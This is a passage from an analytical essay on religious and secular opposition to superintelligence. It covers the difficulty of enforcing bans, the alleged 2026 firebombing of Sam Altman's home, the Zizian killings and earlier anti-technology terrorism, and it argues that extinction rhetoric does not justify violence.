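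Outsiders who keep building matter most for a ban that aims to prevent superintelligence. A community can survive losing some members. If 2% of its people abandoned a rule each year and nobody replaced them, about 82% would still be keeping it after ten years. But if twenty companies and governments could build a superintelligence, and each independently had a 2% chance every year of breaking a ban on doing so, the chance that all twenty would keep the ban for ten years would be less than 2%. These figures are invented, and inspections could deter cheats and catch them before they finished. Still, the calculation shows why a rule that would count as a success in Lakewood could fail to prevent the danger that worries Eliezer Yudkowsky.

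In 1139 the Second Lateran Council prohibited the use of crossbows and bows against Christians, on pain of excommunication. Nearly every ruler in western Europe acknowledged the Church's authority, and excommunication was a serious penalty, but rulers kept hiring crossbowmen because a king who gave them up could expect to face them in the next battle. AI is more like the crossbow than like Hoel's human-animal hybrids, because those who give it up may face rivals who still use it. A religious ban on AI would face the added difficulty that many of its builders do not recognise any religious authority.

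Believers could still make a difference through the law. If even a third of the Americans who say "never" based their vote on the issue, few politicians could ignore them. The bloc would need to include secular voters and people of several faiths, who would have to agree on a text. Clergy have so far managed to agree on joint statements by making the prohibition conditional on safety and public consent. A movement that insisted on a permanent commandment would probably be smaller and more devoted, and it would have a harder time winning the votes needed for enforcement.

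## Whether talk of holy war against AI leads to violence

Early on Friday 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He had called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat service Discord, and no other known attack has such a direct link to *Dune*.

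### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to the state charges, and what follows is the prosecutors' account. The federal complaint alleges that he travelled from Texas to kill Altman (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The bottle landed on top of a metal gate and started a small fire. Less than an hour later he reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and hit the glass doors with a chair. He told security staff that he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside" (Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi, *‘If I am going to advocate for others to kill’*, 2026). Police say they found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document on him. The attacks injured nobody.

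The document has three parts. The first, "Your Last Warning", argues against AI and calls for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, with names and addresses for several of them. The second discusses the danger AI poses to humanity and "our impending extinction", and the third is a letter to Altman. According to the complaint, Moreno-Gama admits in the document that he tried to kill Altman and asks others to join his movement. He allegedly wrote that since he was urging others to kill, "I must lead by example". He emailed a version to his former college in Texas on the day of the attack.

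San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson, other crimes and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. She called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life" (Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026)). The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors added charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The "firearm" is probably the Molotov cocktail, because federal law counts incendiary bombs as firearms. The U.S. attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

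Police have also considered whether he had help. According to records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle, they searched for a young woman who phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a gun in a room registered to him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the woman may have known nothing of any plan.

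His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best" and said he had been in an acute mental health crisis, according to Ground News' *Man Accused of Molotov Cocktail Attack on Sam Altman Held*. In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which a California court suspends a prosecution while the defendant is treated. His lawyers weren't pursuing it at that point. At a hearing on 8 July, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors would have to show they had enough evidence for a trial.

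The FBI's acting head in San Francisco said the attack was planned and "not spontaneous". That doesn't necessarily rebut the defence, because people with serious mental illness can plan. In a 2015 study, Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 terrorists who acted alone with a similar number who belonged to groups. About 32% of the lone attackers had a history of mental illness, against about 3% of the group members, and the lone attackers with an illness prepared much as those without one did. A political belief and a psychotic illness can also reinforce each other. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, his fear of extinction may still have determined whom he attacked, even if it doesn't explain why he became violent.

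### Whether his motive was religious

Very little in the published parts of the document is religious. The letter to Altman says that if he survives "by some miracle", Moreno-Gama would take it as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". Moreno-Gama may have meant that God would be sparing Altman for a purpose, or he may have wanted solemn words, as people who never pray often do when they write about death. Nothing else that prosecutors have quoted refers to God, scripture or a commandment. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that neighbours described the owners of the Texas house where Moreno-Gama lived as involved with their church, but that is not evidence of his own faith.

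He argues from the threat of extinction, so his argument would fail if somebody proved that AI was safe, whereas a sacred ban would still apply. The document is therefore closer to secular warnings about AI risk than to the Orange Catholic Bible, although the people who usually give those warnings don't call for murder.

His Discord name is weak evidence either way. Plenty of people joke about the Butlerian Jihad, and if Charles McBryde is right that the revolt in Herbert's novels was against technocracy, he could have chosen the name out of anger at powerful companies as easily as from a belief that thinking machines are sinful. The name would be stronger evidence if he had chosen it shortly before the attack or had discussed the novels with anyone.

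The Discord forum belonged to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. He had joined about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Discord later banned him for "off-platform behavior". PauseAI and Stop AI, a separate group known for blocking the entrances to OpenAI's offices, both condemned the attack and said he was not a member. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate.

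### The Zizians

People who suspect that fear of AI breeds violence often also cite the Zizians. Outsiders gave that name to a small group around Ziz LaSota, a blogger who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s hoping to work on AI risk. LaSota attended workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught reasoning skills partly to train people who could reduce that risk, and then fell out with its staff. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others who had blocked the way to one of the centre's retreats in the woods north of San Francisco. The group did have a connection with the rationalists, but its members had treated them as enemies for years by the time anybody died.

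Investigators have linked the group to six deaths. In 2022, some members allegedly attacked their landlord in California, Curtis Lind, and one of them, Emma Borhanian, died in the fight. On New Year's Eve that year, Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, were shot and killed at their home in Pennsylvania. Lind survived the attack but was killed in January 2025. Days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car in Vermont, and he and a passenger, Felix Bauckholt, died in the gunfight that followed. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported that seven members were in jail in three states, all awaiting trial. *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026) reported that one of them left jail on bail that February.

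The cases have moved slowly:

- Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland and could face the death penalty. In July 2026 her lawyers argued that agents had tried to detain her and Bauckholt for "alien smuggling" while knowing that Bauckholt, a German, had a valid visa (Elder-Connors (2026), in *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*). The case had its first hearing in over a year that September, and the judge, worried about how slowly prosecutors were sharing evidence, set another for 23 November (Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).
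- Michelle Zajko faces two charges of first-degree murder over her parents' deaths. The prosecutor said he was certain that she was in the house and arranged the killings, but didn't know who her accomplices were. She had earlier written to the press, "I didn't murder my parents" (Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*).
- Maximilian Snyder faces a charge of killing Lind. Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham face charges over the earlier attack on him, and Dao's lawyer says his client is not guilty.
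- LaSota, whom the authorities describe as the group's apparent leader, will represent herself against a federal gun charge in Maryland (Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

Beliefs about AI explain little of this violence. The members appear to hold radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights and gender identity too. The dead were a landlord, two parents, a border agent and two of the group's own members, none of whom built AI. The landlord had been trying to evict members over unpaid rent, and the Vermont shooting began with a traffic stop.

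Ideas from the AI-risk community may have contributed less directly. In thinking about how advanced AIs might bargain, rationalists have long discussed whether it is wise never to give in to a threat, since people have no reason to threaten someone who is known never to yield. Several people who followed LaSota's writing think she made never giving in a rule for daily life. Applying that rule to a landlord or a police officer can turn small disputes into dangerous ones. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a theory until the trials produce evidence about what each defendant was thinking, and no court has convicted any of them of the killings. Illness, isolation and loyalty to a forceful leader could explain the violence equally well.

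### Older attacks on technology

Violence against technology is much older than the current fear of AI. In *Stop the Machines* (2025), Mauro Lubrano, who studies terrorism at the University of Bath, finds it mainly among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and ecofascists. The anarchists see technology as a means of domination, the eco-extremists want revenge for the destruction of wild nature, and the ecofascists combine a love of nature with racism. All three regard modern technology as a single system that nobody can reform, though they agree on little else. They therefore consider laboratories, phone masts and power lines legitimate targets.

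The best-known attacker, Ted Kaczynski, was a former mathematics professor who sent or planted 16 bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. In Mexico, a group called Individualists Tending to the Wild sent a parcel bomb to a technological university in 2011 and injured two professors. In 2012, anarchists in Genoa shot the head of an Italian nuclear company in the leg.

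Religion plays a small part in this history. Kaczynski's manifesto is a secular argument about freedom, though he suggests that nature "could perhaps be idealized on a religious basis" because it already inspires reverence. He was thinking about how to attract followers, as Erik Hoel was when he proposed a commandment. The Mexican group and its admirers come closest to being holy warriors against technology, since some of their later statements invoke pagan spirits, but they are few and they oppose civilisation in general.

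Two incidents in 2026 show that attackers have begun to include AI among their targets. In January, arsonists burned power cables in Berlin and left about 45,000 homes without electricity. A letter claiming responsibility on behalf of a left-wing extremist group criticised fossil fuels and the energy that AI consumes. In April, a few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired at the house of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that said "No data centers". Neither message appealed to God. The Berlin letter was about climate and capitalism, and neighbours of planned data centres usually complain about noise, water and electricity bills.

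Moreno-Gama does not fit Lubrano's scheme well. The document attributed to him is directed at AI companies and their investors, and there is no sign that he wanted to abolish phones or power stations. If he did act on a fear of extinction, he may be a newer kind of attacker, who does not oppose technology in general but thinks AI is about to kill everyone. Researchers who look for attackers only among anarchists and ecofascists could miss such people.

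### Whether the language licenses violence

Hours after the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping to dissuade the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Many people went further, concluding that anyone who announces the end of the world shares the blame when a listener acts on it.

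Their reasoning is easy to follow. Most people think it is right to use force against someone who is about to commit mass murder if nothing else will stop him. If an AI company really is about to kill everyone on earth, its chief executive looks like such a person. A listener who takes the warning literally may wonder why the people giving it are only collecting signatures, and would say something like "lead by example". This argument depends very little on the word "jihad", because a person could reach the same conclusion from a warning of extinction.

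But even on those terms, justifying an attack also requires believing that killing one person would prevent the catastrophe and that no peaceful method could. Neither belief is reasonable. Several companies in at least two countries are building similar systems, and OpenAI would replace a murdered chief executive within days. Governments would probably respond by guarding AI companies more closely and treating peaceful campaigners as suspects, which would make a treaty harder to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international agreement, and critics have quoted the line against him ever since. He was describing states that enforce a rule everyone knows in advance. He opposes attacks by individuals, partly because they wouldn't work.

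Some campaigners hope to reduce the danger by sounding less certain. This is worth doing because certainty isn't justified anyway, but it may not deter someone who thinks in expected deaths. Even a small chance of extinction comes to millions of expected deaths, as in Rob Reid's sums, and that seems to justify almost anything. A rule against murder that holds however many expected deaths are at stake is better protection. Most religions already have such a rule against killing, like the one Hoel sought against thinking machines, and Pope Leo rejected holy war in his encyclical. Clergy who join the campaign to restrain AI could therefore make it less violent, provided they repeat the rule against killing often and don't assume everyone knows it.

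America's long conflict over abortion is the most useful comparison. Tens of millions of Americans believe that abortion kills a child, many of them for religious reasons, and by their count it has killed tens of millions since 1973. Almost none of these Americans have ever hurt anyone, but attackers have murdered at least 11 people connected with clinics since 1993 and carried out more than 200 bombings and arson attacks since the 1970s. So a tiny minority of an overwhelmingly peaceful movement can make an ordinary job dangerous. In 1993 Paul Hill, a former Presbyterian minister, circulated a statement defending the killing of doctors who perform abortions. The next year he shot dead a doctor and the doctor's escort in Florida. Hill went from justifying violence to committing it, as prosecutors say Moreno-Gama did.

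Hill's history suggests that language is most dangerous when it approves of an attack or marks out particular people as enemies. "Butlerian Jihad" does neither by itself, and most people who use it are joking, though it's still a foolish slogan for a peaceful campaign. Paul Kingsnorth's approval of bombing data centres that are developing superhuman AI is worse, even though he wants nobody hurt. Several companies openly say they are trying to build such an AI, so a listener could easily decide that their data centres qualify. Supporters of AI use such language too. Peter Thiel talks of "legionnaires of the Antichrist", and Marc Andreessen equates slowing AI with murder. Anyone who blames the doomers for Moreno-Gama should be equally worried about what a disturbed admirer of Thiel might do to one of the people he named.

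Experiments on milder language give some support to the worry that talk of holy war leads to violence. In a 2014 study, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe showed Americans political messages that contained either fighting metaphors or neutral words. The metaphors increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities, but had little effect on other people. The study measured only attitudes, and very few people who approve of violence in a survey ever commit any. Still, a speaker with a million followers can't keep such language from reaching the aggressive people among them.

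### Whether open movements restrain people

Campaigners reply that a legal, public movement gives frightened people an alternative to violence and can notice when one of them is becoming dangerous. By Stop AI's own account, one of its founders assaulted another member in November 2025 for refusing him access to the group's money, and made statements renouncing non-violence. The group expelled him, warned the police and told AI companies that their employees might be at risk. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors, and no attack followed. Stop AI accepted considerable embarrassment to try to prevent violence, which a group avoids if it only condemns violence afterwards.

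PauseAI had much less evidence to act on. Thirty-four messages over two years, only one of them ambiguous, would not have given a moderator much reason to call the police. Friends and relatives often know more. In another study, Paul Gill and colleagues found that nearly two thirds of 119 lone attackers had told family or friends that they intended to do something violent. Members of a movement who know one another from local meetings are more likely to hear such things than members of an online forum.

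Driving the movement out of public life would also be a mistake. If people can't say openly that AI might kill everyone, those who believe it will say it in private groups where nobody disagrees with them. The Zizians became dangerous after they cut themselves off from a community that constantly argued with them. That is only one example, and their isolation may have been a symptom of what was going wrong rather than its cause. But it fits what researchers have found about other small violent groups, including Aum Shinrikyo, whose members lived in closed communes.

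### How much one attack can show

There is almost no data on whether talk of extinction or holy war increases violence. If the attack on Altman's home was the only one of its kind in a year, and such attacks happen independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from one attack in 40 years to more than five a year. Neither a second attack next year nor a year without one would show that the danger had changed.

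Very many people have also been exposed to this language. According to the Future of Life Institute's poll, roughly 80 million American adults think that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Even if one of them tried to kill someone over that belief, it would be a very poor way to identify attackers. It is more useful to ask whether the attackers would have been violent without it. Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he was psychotic, and someone in that state might have fixed on a different enemy if AI had not been in the news.

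If he is tried, phone records and witnesses may show when he began to fear extinction, whether his illness came first, which writers he was reading and whether anyone encouraged him. If he had been quoting a preacher or campaigner who approved of killing, that person would bear some responsibility. If he had mostly been reading sober estimates of AI risk, campaigners could not remove the danger by choosing gentler words.
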